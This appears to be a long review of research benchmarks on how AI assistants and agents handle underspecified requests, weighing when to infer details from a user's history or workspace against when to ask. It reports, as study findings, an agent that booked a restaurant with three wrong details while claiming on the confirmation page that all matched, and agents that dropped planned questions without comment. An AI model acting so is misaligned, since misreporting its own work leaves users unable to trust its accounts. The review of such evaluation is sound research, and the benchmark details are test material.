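| Assuming shared conventions | "The usual fields" |
| Assuming the assistant has access | Telling it to inspect a log on the user's desktop |
| Referring vaguely to earlier work | "The function above" |
| Leaving out safeguards | No mention of invalid or missing input |

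What the user means also stays consistent, so a private term from the first session has the same meaning in the tenth.

After the opening request, the tested model can either ask a question or submit code, and a simulated user replies. The session ends after eight turns or when a judge, relying mainly on hidden tests, accepts the code. Each user's first five sessions serve as history, and the other five are test items, for a total of 300 across all users. Every model attempted each test item once with no history and once with the same user's five earlier sessions in its prompt.

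Xu and colleagues report three measures. *First-turn success* is the share of sessions in which the model's first reply is correct code, and *eventual success* is the share solved within eight turns. The third is the average number of turns, with failed sessions counted as eight.

On average across 12 recent models, history raised first-turn success by 15.6 percentage points and eventual success by 6.8 points, and saved 0.81 turns. First-turn success rose for every model, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.8, from 24.3% to 60.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose only from 15.3% to 17.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-turn success rose from 2.7% to 18.3%, but its eventual success fell slightly, from 79.0% to 78.7%. History seems mostly to have helped models solve problems sooner that they would have solved anyway.

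GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 90% of the original, complete problems on the first try. Xu and colleagues treat the gap between a score and that figure as room for improvement, but some of the gap may be impossible to close. A user's history might show that "the small ones" always refers to a numerical limit, but not what the limit is this time. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 requests can be resolved from the history (the number $s$ in the earlier example), so it is unclear how well an ideal assistant would score.

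### Personal history or general examples

Xu and colleagues gave three of the models five sessions from other users to test whether the history had to come from the right user. They also tried three ways of processing the right user's sessions. The table shows first-turn success in each condition.

| History in the prompt | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
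| Other users' sessions | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Same user's sessions | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| Same user's sessions, processed by mem0 | 11.7% | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| Same user's sessions, processed by A-mem | 29.3% | 11.7% | 22.7% |
| Same user's sessions, with history gating | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

For GPT-5.5, strangers' sessions produced 26.7 of the 28.7 points that history added. The user's own sessions added the other 2.0, a difference of six sessions out of 300 that could easily be chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro also gained 2.0 points from the user's own sessions, and hardly anything from strangers'. Only GLM-5.2 gained clearly from personal history, which added 12.0 points to the 16.0 it got from strangers' sessions. Using the user's own sessions instead of strangers' had no clear effect on eventual success for any of the three models. GPT-5.5's success rate was 85.0% with strangers'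 sessions and 84.3% with the user's own.

Two of the paper's tables conflict on the GLM-5.2 result. One table breaks down GLM-5.2's results with same-user history by difficulty. Averaged over the 300 sessions, its rows come to 34.7% first-turn success, 89.0% eventual success and 2.64 turns, which are exactly the figures in the other table for strangers' sessions. The difficulty table most likely used the wrong run, but it would be good to confirm the 12-point gap because it is the main evidence for a personal effect in CAPA.

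A model could learn from strangers' sessions that a vague request in this setting calls for a short, self-contained function. The sessions may also encourage it to submit code immediately instead of asking. All the problems come from HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, so a model that sees five of them might recognise the source and recall the sixth. If GPT-5.5's gain came from any of these effects, a developer could get most of it by putting five worked examples in the system prompt, without storing anyone's history.

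The comparison could also understate the value of personal history. Each user has two of six habits, so about 60% of the other users share at least one habit with any given user. A stranger's sessions may therefore reveal part of what the user's own sessions would.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows that swapping histories can also exaggerate how much a user's own history matters. Its model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six articles from the user's history. Replacing these with a random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. A similar user's articles lowered it by only 3.6 points, and an artificial history with the same categories and similar text lowered it by 0.9. Most of the original drop therefore came from a change of topic. For users who were not in the training data, accuracy was only 0.65 points higher with their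 own history than with a similar user's, and the confidence interval included zero.

CAPA's data would allow a similar check. Each pair of habits belongs to four users with different personalities, so a tester could replace a user's history with that of someone who has the same habits but a different personality, or the same personality but different habits. This would help show whether GLM-5.2 learned how a user's unclear requests are usually resolved or only adjusted to the user's vocabulary and tone.

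### Memory systems and history gating

Products often store a processed version of past sessions. Mem0 extracts facts from the sessions and retrieves those that seem relevant, while A-mem organises them into linked notes. In CAPA, both systems lowered first-turn success compared with pasting in the five sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with either system than with no history.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the two systems weren't designed to find patterns in how a user's unclear requests get resolved. A memory might record that someone works with laboratory data but drop the exchange in which they explained what they meant by "sample sequence", so the assistant would still have to ask.

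The paper proposes *history gating*, in which a second model reads the history before the assistant replies. If the history contains consistent evidence about what this user means, the gate points the assistant to the most informative session. If not, it identifies what is still unresolved so the assistant can ask. Compared with raw history, gating raised first-turn success by 13.3 points for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for GLM-5.2 and 0.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Eventual success changed by at most a point for all three.

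The gate has the assistant explicitly look for personal evidence before asking a question, which is probably a good idea. However, GPT-5.5 did nearly as well with strangers' sessions as with the user's own, so the gate may have helped partly by encouraging the model to write code sooner. Running the gate on strangers' sessions would test this. If the assistant is really checking for personal evidence, it should find less there and ask more often.

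More history does not always improve accuracy. *APeB* (2026) tests whether models can use records of a shopper's past behavior to work out which product the shopper wants. Shuffling the histories lowered accuracy for both models tested, which suggests that they were using personal evidence. Lengthening the history from 60 to 240 records did not raise accuracy. When GPT-5.2 first condensed the records into a list of preferences, accuracy rose by one or two points for two weaker models and hardly changed for GPT-5.2.

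### What CAPA's scores don't separate

A model can miss first-turn success by asking a question or by submitting the wrong code. Suppose the history resolves the ambiguity in 60 of 100 requests. One model acts on those 60 and asks about the other 40. Another writes code for all 100, gets the same 60 right, and waits for the user to correct the rest. Both have a first-turn success of 60%. If one reply from the user is always enough for a model to reach a correct solution, both also solve all 100 requests and average 1.4 turns. All three measures are identical, although the second model made 40 unstated assumptions.

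The figures hint at which kind of failure occurred. Without history, GPT-5.5 solved only 2.3% of sessions on the first turn but 74.3% eventually, so it was probably asking questions first. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, solved 18.3% on the first turn and 23.3% eventually, which looks more like guessing. Counting the questions, split by whether the history contained the answer, would give much better evidence and should be possible from CAPA's transcripts.

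The users in CAPA also never change their habits, because Xu and colleagues checked each session against the user's assigned habits and revised any that departed from them. Relying on a user's history is therefore never a mistake in CAPA, but a real user might have recently switched from z-scores to min-max scaling.

### Real conversations with and without their earlier turns

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, used 180 real conversations, half from commercial logs and half from PRISM, a public research collection. GPT-5.4 mini answered the final user message in each conversation once with the rest of the conversation and once without it. Its instructions were to ask a short question instead of guessing if essential information was missing. GPT-5.5 then read the full conversation and judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do.

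After weighting the sample to match the collections it came from, Tannenbaum found such a difference in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 34–56%). The rate was 68.5% in the commercial logs and 35.4% in PRISM. GPT-5.5 rated the answer with full context more satisfactory in 36% of cases and less satisfactory in 6%.

The 44.7% can't be taken as the share of messages that depend on earlier turns, because the model wrote only one answer per condition and two answers to the same prompt can also differ. This variation seems to matter in a third condition, where the model had a summary of the earlier turns, of at most 160 words. Its answers were as satisfactory on average as those written with the full conversation, yet 30.8% differed materially from them. The summary may have lost something in some of these cases, but in others the model may have given a different good answer to an open question.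 Generating two answers from each full conversation would have shown how much difference to expect by chance. The satisfaction ratings are better evidence that context helped.

In 14.4% of cases, the two answers differed in whether they asked for clarification or refused. This result is the closest to what a clarification benchmark measures, but it combines questions with refusals and doesn't show which version asked more often. A model with only the last message would presumably ask more often, given its instructions, but it could also have missed that a question was needed, as with the two Sarahs in the address book.

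### Retrieved passages and fewer questions

Retrieved documents usually contain facts about the world, which may not show what the user meant. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested ten models, GPT-4.1 and older, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. The dataset labels 575 of these as ambiguous because they have several possible answers. Each model responded to every question with and without Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 nano checked the responses for clarifying questions.

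The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models rarely asked clarifying questions without the passages, and they asked even fewer with them. The table shows the three models that asked most often and the average for all ten.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions, without → with passages | Asked about unambiguous questions, without → with passages |
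|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.9% → 2.4% | 5.4% → 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0.3% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.9% → 1.0% | 2.8% → 0.2% |
| Average of all ten | 1.2% → 0.4% | 0.9% → 0.1% |

Passages often can't settle what the user meant, so fewer questions aren't necessarily an improvement. For example, "Who played Annie?" could refer to the film versions of 1982, 1999 or 2014. A passage listing all three casts makes it easier to name an actress, but it also makes the ambiguity more obvious. The only way to find out which version the user has in mind is still to ask, unless it came up in an earlier turn.

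With passages, the number of Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses that contained a question fell from about 51 to 16 out of 1,000. About 21 of the questions that disappeared were needless because they concerned clear queries. The other 14 or so concerned ambiguous queries, where a question might have been useful. The model did become more selective, since it now asked far more often about ambiguous queries than about clear ones.

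The models could often recognise ambiguity when asked about it directly. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but asked for clarification in only 0.5% of its answers to them. When given passages, it called only 62% of them ambiguous, while its accuracy on unambiguous questions rose from 38% to 64%. Su and Cardie think the passages acted mainly as a cue that the question could be answered. Joren and colleagues similarly found that adding documents made models less likely to decline to answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, called more questions ambiguous when it had passages, including the unambiguous ones.

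A model can respond without asking a question and still not silently assume one reading. It could answer "Who played Annie?" by naming all three actresses, which would be a plain answer under GPT-5 nano's categories. The experiment also has no user with a particular reading in mind, so a model can be scored as correct for answering about a different Annie from the one a real user might mean. Newer models may ask more often than these did.

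### Context for the model and context for the judge

So far the context has gone to the model that answers. Someone also has to judge the answer, and the judge may or may not see the same context. This can reverse the verdict on a clarifying question. Suppose an assistant replies "Which button do you mean?" to the earlier request about the Cancel and Save buttons:

| Does the model see the earlier turn? | Does the judge see it? | Likely verdict on the question |
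|---|---|---|
| No | No | A good question |
| No | Yes | Needless, although the model had no way to know |
| Yes | No | A good question, although the model already had the answer |
| Yes | Yes | Needless |

Malaviya and colleagues tested three of these four combinations in 2024, leaving out the one in which only the model sees the context. They studied ordinary answers rather than clarifying questions, because they suspected that judges in benchmarks had to compare answers to queries that left too much unspecified.

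The researchers began with 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare chatbots. GPT-4o sorted them into types, and a query could belong to more than one. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and only 2% as ambiguous. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, or 53%, needed more context. An assistant shouldn't ask for clarification on all of these, since many open-ended queries, such as "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", have a reasonable general answer. The models were also given only the queries, so the count doesn't show how many would be unclear in actual use.

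For each of the 1,881 queries, language models wrote an average of 9.3 follow-up questions with possible answers, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers to serve as the context. Few people would answer nine questions to find out whether coffee is good for them, so this context is more like what an assistant might have in memory than what it could learn by asking. Human reviewers of a sample considered about 76% of the questions important.

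People and language models then compared answers from three pairs of models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model in each pair won. The rest were ties.

| Pair | Judges | Nobody sees context | Only the judge sees it | Both see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
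| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When only the judges saw the context, human judges preferred the same model in each of the three pairs as they had without it. When the models also saw the context and wrote new answers, human preferences reversed in two pairs. These reversals therefore seem to reflect how well the models used context. Model judges changed their preferences even when the answers stayed the same, reversing them in two pairs and favoring one model in the third, where the two had been nearly tied. Each human comparison covered at most 100 queries, so the smaller differences in those rows could be noise.

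Judges also agreed with each other more often when they had context. Agreement rose by 3–11 points among model judges and 3–9 points among people, though only one of the six increases among people was statistically significant. However, the instructions also changed. Model judges without context only had to choose the better response, while those with context had to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of them. Human judges with context also rated each item before choosing. Judges who share a checklist will tend to agree, whether or not it reflects what a user cares about.

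Giving judges the same kind of checklist in both conditions would help separate these effects. Giving them irrelevant context is another possible control. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most model judges' accuracy on safety questions barely changed when they received unrelated information, so extra text alone is probably not the explanation.

*CULTURE-CMT* (2026) had models translate social media comments with and without the surrounding thread. With the thread, culturally invalid translations fell from 30.1% to 21.7% for GLM-5.2 in its non-thinking mode. They did not fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its thinking mode. The judge's prompt also changed, so the size of GLM-5.2's gain is uncertain.

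### Later tests of the judge's context

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. They had language models compare answers to coding problems from the point of view of four imaginary users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced programmer. The models that wrote the answers received the original problem, a version rewritten for that user, or a control version with impersonal rewording.

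With the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons judged for the beginner and 91% of those judged for the advanced programmer. The prompts were the same for both users, so the difference came mainly from what the judge was told about the user. Rewriting the problems for the beginner raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 77%, while the control rewording raised it only to 6%. Giving context to either the judge or the model can therefore reverse a ranking. But the users were imaginary, and two of the three judges for this pair were the models being compared.

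Judging answers without context has more serious consequences when they give advice on health or money. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that anyone might ask. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile of the person asking. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". When the profile described someone highly vulnerable, for example because of low income, debt and isolation, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people at low risk, the answers scored 5 to 6. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

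In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question before the model answered. Some versions used the facts people said they would be most likely to mention, and others used the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither kind fully closed the gap between the two ratings, perhaps partly because the judge had a profile covering 14 factors, while the model had at most five. The model also replied only once, so it couldn't ask about the remaining facts and use the answers.

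## Tests that separate what can be found from what must be asked

An assistant can mishandle an unclear request by asking for something it could find in its context or by guessing at something only the user knows. Overall scores such as CAPA's can hide which error it made. To count both errors, researchers can label each missing detail, rather than the whole request, as inferable or ask-only. The assistant must find the inferable details in its context and ask the user for the others. Because one request can contain both kinds, an assistant can't do well by always asking or by never asking.

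### One restaurant booking

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is such a test for agents that operate a phone. It runs in an iPhone simulator with 26 imitation apps, which hold the data of one fictional person, Jordan Avery. The agent sees the screen and can tap, type, swipe or send Jordan a question. Its prompt includes a log of 3,051 past events on the phone, such as bookings, payments and messages.

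In one task, Jordan wants a table for dinner tomorrow night at a nice Japanese restaurant. The request leaves out at least three details. Jordan picks a seating preference for every restaurant booking and usually sits at the bar in an izakaya (a Japanese pub), so the agent can infer the seating. It can learn the party size (three) and the time (7:30 p.m.) only by asking a simulated user.

One agent chose an izakaya where Jordan had eaten a week earlier. It took the first free slot, at 7 p.m., kept the app's default of two guests, and set no seating preference. On the confirmation page, it noted that everything matched the request. It booked the table without asking any questions and got all three details wrong.

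Ning and colleagues sort such errors into four types. In a *silent default*, like the party size here, the agent accepts the app's pre-filled value without treating it as a choice. In a *silent guess*, the agent notices that an ask-only detail is unspecified and fills it in anyway. For example, when Jordan needed a ride "with friends", an agent assumed a group of at most four, but there were five. The other two types concern inferable details. In a *missed inference*, like the seating here, the agent never considers the detail. In a *wrong inference*, the agent considers the history but draws the wrong conclusion.

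If the agent had asked about the party size, the time and the seating, it could have made the right booking, but the question about seating would still have been over-asking.

### How iPrefBench labels and scores details

Coding agents drafted 188 candidate tasks from the apps' code, the log and a profile of Jordan. Eight people revised them and checked where each missing detail could come from. Two people then ran the tasks in the simulator, and 130 remained.

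A detail counted as inferable only if the log contained an explicit fact or a dominant pattern. If the evidence was weak or mixed, the reviewers edited Jordan's data until it supported a clear preference. An ask-only detail had to be impossible to recover from the log. Where possible, the reviewers also gave it a value different from the app's default, so that a careless agent would rarely be right by luck. The average task has about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only ones. In 54 of the 130 tasks, no detail is ask-only, so an agent that asks in every task will often ask when it shouldn't.

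A language model judge checks whether the agent completed the required actions and got each detail right. A task counts as a success only if everything is right. The judge also splits the agent's messages into separate requests for information. For task $t$, let $U_t$ be the set of ask-only details, $E_t$ the ones that the agent asked about, and $Q_t$ all its requests, including repeats. Then

$$\mathrm{Recall} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t|} \qquad \mathrm{Precision} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}$$

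Low recall means the agent missed necessary questions, and low precision means that it asked unnecessary ones. In the restaurant task, asking about the party size, the time and the seating would give a recall of 2/2 and a precision of 2/3.

However, an irrelevant or repeated question lowers precision just as much as a question whose answer is in the log, so precision doesn't isolate over-asking. The judge could separate these cases by also matching each request to the list of inferable details.

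### Results for seven agents

The table gives percentages for the seven agents that Ning and colleagues tested.

| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
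| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

The agents completed 78–92% of the required actions, so most could operate the phone fairly well. They had more trouble with the details, especially the ask-only ones. The recall figures are consistent with a total of 113 ask-only details. On that basis, Claude Opus 5 made 76 separate requests for information, 50 of them necessary, and never asked about the other 63 ask-only details. The agents had difficulty deciding to ask, but when they did, their questions were nearly always specific and answerable.

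Ning and colleagues also required two agents to list whatever couldn't be determined from the log and ask the user about it before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85%, and the share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 39% to 54%. But its precision fell from 60% to 42%, as necessary requests rose from 29 to 96 and unnecessary ones from 19 to 130.

Sonnet 5 made 178 extra requests and completed 19 more tasks. If each request takes the user a minute, the extra questions are worthwhile when a failed task loses the user more than about nine minutes. Some of the unnecessary questions may come from the procedure, since the agent had to ask before it could open an app and look.

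Another experiment varied how much of the log the agent saw. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and giving it the full log did not raise the score further. Precision improved with more history, but recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Retrieved Wikipedia passages had a similar effect in the earlier experiment with AmbigQA questions.

The record shows what the agent did in the apps, but not whether it consulted the relevant log entry before asking, because the log is already in the prompt. In another task, Jordan wanted to pay back a friend who had paid for Jordan's concert ticket. The agent asked which friend it was, explaining that it hadn't found the payment in the payment app's recent feed. Anyone with the saved screenshots and taps could check that claim, but an agent that asked without looking would get the same recall and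 precision.

### Histories with nobody to ask

Most personalization tests provide a user's history but no way to ask the user questions. Among the 20 other benchmarks that Ning and colleagues compared with theirs, only VitaBench 2.0 and KnowU-Bench include both details that can be inferred and details that can be learned only by asking, and neither labels which are which.

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two months of real records from 91 people's Android phones. It treats the first 80% of each person's records as history and takes test items from the rest. In its scheme, users can leave more unsaid the more regularly an intent recurs. They must give a complete instruction for a one-off intent, but can omit a recurring preference, such as a favourite shopping app. For a routine that happens at similar times and in similar situations, the agent should suggest the action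 before the user says anything.

To find candidate preferences and routines, Lyu and colleagues compared each later record with the most similar past ones and averaged the similarity, so that frequent intents scored higher than isolated ones. They also used entropy to measure how much the time and situation varied, with low entropy indicating a steady habit. The printed formula adds these entropies to the similarity. It should probably subtract them, because adding them would raise the score of an irregular habit. Annotators then checked the candidates against each person's history, and the result was 775 preferences and 215 routines.

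A graded scale like this is closer to the probability $p$ in the earlier rule than a yes/no label is. But the benchmark gives the agent no way to ask, so it treats every omitted preference as inferable. It scores the agent's actions and suggestions, which don't show whether the agent consulted the relevant records first.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) also requires the agent to infer every missing preference. A tool call needs a value for each of its settings, such as the class of a flight, and users often omit some. The benchmark, MPT, has 4,695 items of three kinds. In *recall* items, the missing value appears several times in the user's history. In *induction* items, it appears once, so the agent must look for supporting evidence elsewhere. In *transfer* items, it never appears. For example, a user who has booked a cheap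 restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car would probably want an economy flight, even though no earlier session involved flights.

The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100 when the request came without the opening turns of the current session.

| What GPT-5 had | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
| Notes from A-MEM | 61.4 | 58.5 | 19.6 |
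| A preference summary from PREFINE | 82.3 | 76.2 | 39.9 |

Yoon and colleagues propose PREFINE, a method in which a language model writes a hypothesis about the user's preferences after each session. A checking step compares the hypothesis with everything the user has done so far, and if it fails, the model revises it, up to five times. The results suggest that the full history often contained the evidence but GPT-5 didn't draw the right conclusion from it. GPT-5's transfer score with the full history doubled to 42.9 when the request kept the opening turns of the current session.

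Even with PREFINE, GPT-5 scored only 40 on transfer items. If we treat that score as a 40% chance of being right, asking a one-minute question would take less time on average than guessing whenever a mistake wasted more than 1.7 minutes. MPT gives no credit for asking and scores only the final tool call. The prompt or the memory system supplies the history, so MPT doesn't test whether the agent would choose to consult it.

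### Databases that an agent can search

In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can both look for information and ask for it. The agent must turn a user's question into an SQL database query. At each step, it can explore the database, ask a simulated user, or submit its query, which ends the task. Exploring includes listing tables, reading what columns mean, looking up definitions and running trial queries.

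In one example, the user of a museum database wants a ranking of the artifacts that need urgent care. After exploring, the agent planned five questions. The user's first answer was to rank by the Conservation Priority Index, so the agent dropped a question about environmental risk that was no longer relevant. The database had a column named ConservePriorityScore, which looked like the index, but the user said not to use it, so the agent added a question about the index's formula. An agent that only searched the database might well have used the wrong column.

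The agent also asked whether "historical era" meant the column for the artifact's dynasty, and the user confirmed that it did. This question didn't address any of the example's three annotated ambiguities, and the agent could reasonably have assumed the answer from the column list.

Li and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct from whether the agent asked about every annotated ambiguity. If the agent fails to ask about at least one, they call a correct answer an *ungrounded success* and an incorrect answer a *silent failure*. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 requests, which had an average of 3.6 annotated ambiguities each.

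| Method | Correct | Ambiguities asked about | Correct, all asked | Correct, some skipped | Questions per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides freely | 74.3% | 73.9% | 33.9% | 40.4% | 2.3 |
| Database information supplied at the start | 69.6% | 70.8% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 2.0 |
| Agent told to plan its questions | 79.5% | 80.8% | 42.1% | 37.4% | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 81.3% | 87.5% | 49.1% | 32.2% | 4.2 |

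The free agent skipped about a quarter of the ambiguities, although its instructions warned twice, in capitals, that failing to clarify the user's intent would cost the company a million dollars and get the agent fired. When told to plan, it listed 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. It often grew confident after a few answers and dropped the remaining questions without comment. PlanPool keeps the list of questions outside the conversation and blocks submission until the agent has asked or deliberately removed each one.

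Forcing the agent to ask more questions also raised its accuracy, from 65% with a target of two questions to 89% with a target of ten. But with a target of ten, an average of 2.9 questions were about unimportant details and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Another 4.8 matched annotated ambiguities. A typical request has fewer ambiguities than that, so the agent must have asked about some of them more than once.

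The ungrounded successes also raise doubts about the labels. The free agent answered correctly about 70% of the time when it skipped at least one ambiguity, and about 80% when it asked about all of them. Some of the correct answers in the first group may have been lucky guesses, but the database or common sense probably settled others. The two groups contain different requests, so the 10-point gap doesn't measure the value of asking. The experiment with forced questions is better evidence that asking helped.

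When the agent was given all the database information at the start, it asked less and answered less accurately than when it could explore. Accuracy also fell by four to five points on the other two datasets. The instructions differed slightly, because the agent with all the information was told that it no longer needed to explore and should submit once it was confident. Still, a benchmark that puts context in the prompt may not show how an agent behaves when it has to find that information itself.

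The log of each run lists every lookup and question in order, so it can show whether the agent consulted the database before asking. The published scores cover only the questions, the results and the cost. Li and colleagues could use these logs to count how many questions followed a search for the answer.

### Files, tools and repeated trials

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes information from longer tasks in which agents can search files or use other tools. The complete tasks come from three benchmarks covering office work in a simulated company, code repair and general tool use. The released set has 285 incomplete versions.

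Before removing a piece of information, a language model estimates its *criticality*, meaning how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and its *guessability*, meaning whether the agent could recover the right one. Both scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The name of a required output file has a guessability of 0, because the user has to supply it. An input file gets 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder. An obvious default gets 1. The priority for removal is

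$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

In a payroll task, the name of the attendance file scores $1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.5$, while the name of the output file would score 1.

These scores are estimates from a language model, so Pu and colleagues also run the incomplete tasks. They record which of the task's checkpoints each run passes and sort the tasks by the outcomes:

| Class | What happens across the trials | Tasks |
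|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every trial fails | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one trial succeeds, but the results vary | 94 |
| Benign | Every trial succeeds with the same result | 70 |

If every trial fails in the same way, a judge checks whether the agents completed the task as reworded. For example, removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a different but clear task. Pu and colleagues exclude such cases.

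Running the tasks can reveal that an apparently missing detail was easy to find. But failure doesn't prove that the agent could only have learned the detail by asking. An agent that finds the right file 30% of the time will fail all three of three independent trials about a third of the time. Some failures also have nothing to do with the missing information. Four of the 13 office tasks were not fully solved by any of the models used to select them, even with complete instructions.

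The label also depends on the agent. Among the 31 outcome-critical coding tasks, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking and 71% when it could ask a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same tasks without asking and 48% when it could ask. So for many of these tasks, either the repository contained enough information or Sonnet 4.5 made good assumptions. This fits the finding in *RealSWE* that a repository makes up for much of what developers leave out.

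A language model judge assesses the agent's questions by reading the record of each run and applying 21 yes/no flags. One flag marks questions about information the agent could have found by exploring, and another marks questions about things already in the prompt. A third marks agents that ask at least three questions near the start without exploring first.

Pu and colleagues mostly report the flags in groups. One group, over-clarification, includes repeated questions and questions about things already in the prompt. The judge found it in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Another group combines questions the agent could have answered by exploring with failures to ask about critical details. The main results therefore don't show how often agents asked for something that was in the workspace, even though the judge checked for it.

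LHAW also includes an experiment close to the one suggested earlier, in which only the instruction about asking changes. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was waiting with it to answer questions. In another, it was told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 runs, the agent asked 266 questions with the waiting user and 124 with the busy one. Being able to ask raised its average checkpoint score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the busy one. The agent asked most often in outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user (0.99 times per run) and least often in benign tasks with the busy user (0.22 times). It seems to have responded both to how available the user was and to whether the information was missing.

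### Measuring lookup before asking

An agent has to perform an action to look something up before a record can show that it did. The five tests differ in this respect:

| Test | Where the context is | Can the agent ask? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | A log in the prompt, plus the apps | Yes | Lookups in apps, but not use of the log |
| PersonalAlign | Past phone records | No | Final actions or suggestions |
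| MPT | Past sessions, in the prompt or in memory | No | Final tool call |
| Text-to-SQL | A database behind search tools | Yes | Each lookup and question, in order |
| LHAW | Files, repositories and other tools | Yes | Actions and questions, in order |

All five omit how often an agent looked in the right place before it asked. A benchmark could measure this by putting each inferable detail in a known file or message and logging when the agent opens it. The log could then help distinguish between the two assistants in the first section, which both asked "Which button do you mean?"

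An agent doesn't know in advance that a detail can only be learned by asking, so looking first can still be sensible. For such details, the benchmark would have to decide which places were worth checking. It should also penalize each lookup, or an agent could score well by opening every file.

Opening a file doesn't prove that the agent used it, since models can fail to use details they have, as the diary companion in *MemUse* did. A tester could check by changing the detail in the file and running the task again. If the file now says that the other button has a blue border and the agent still makes the border grey, it probably didn't use the file.

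### Who decides that a detail is inferable

Researchers don't always agree on what counts as inferable. In iPrefBench, an agent has to ask about party size because it depends on the occasion. In MPT, travelling or dining alone is a lasting preference, so an agent should infer a party of one from earlier bookings. Both approaches are defensible, since some people nearly always eat alone and others go out with different groups. But an agent that asked "For how many people?" could be marked wrong in MPT for a question that iPrefBench requires.

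The two benchmarks also treat mixed evidence differently. In MPT, a preference counts as inferable if the supporting choices outnumber the conflicting ones, even by three to two. iPrefBench's reviewers would have edited such a history to make the preference clearer. Clear histories make scoring more reliable but leave out borderline cases, which are probably common in real use.

Even in iPrefBench, some labels are debatable. In the restaurant task, the three earlier bookings shown with the example were all for two people, so an agent might reasonably have inferred a party of two. The seating preference might also depend on the party size, because three people may prefer a table to the bar. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% of them right. The two figures use different averages, but the gap suggests that agents could guess some of these details.

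Disputed labels can change the scores considerably. Claude Opus 5 made 76 requests and asked about 50 of the 113 ask-only details. If reviewers reclassified ten of those 50 as inferable, its recall would fall from 44% to 39% and its precision from 66% to 53%. If they instead reclassified ten of the ask-only details it hadn't asked about, its recall would rise to 49% and its precision wouldn't change. By comparison, only two details separate Claude Sonnet 5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro on recall.

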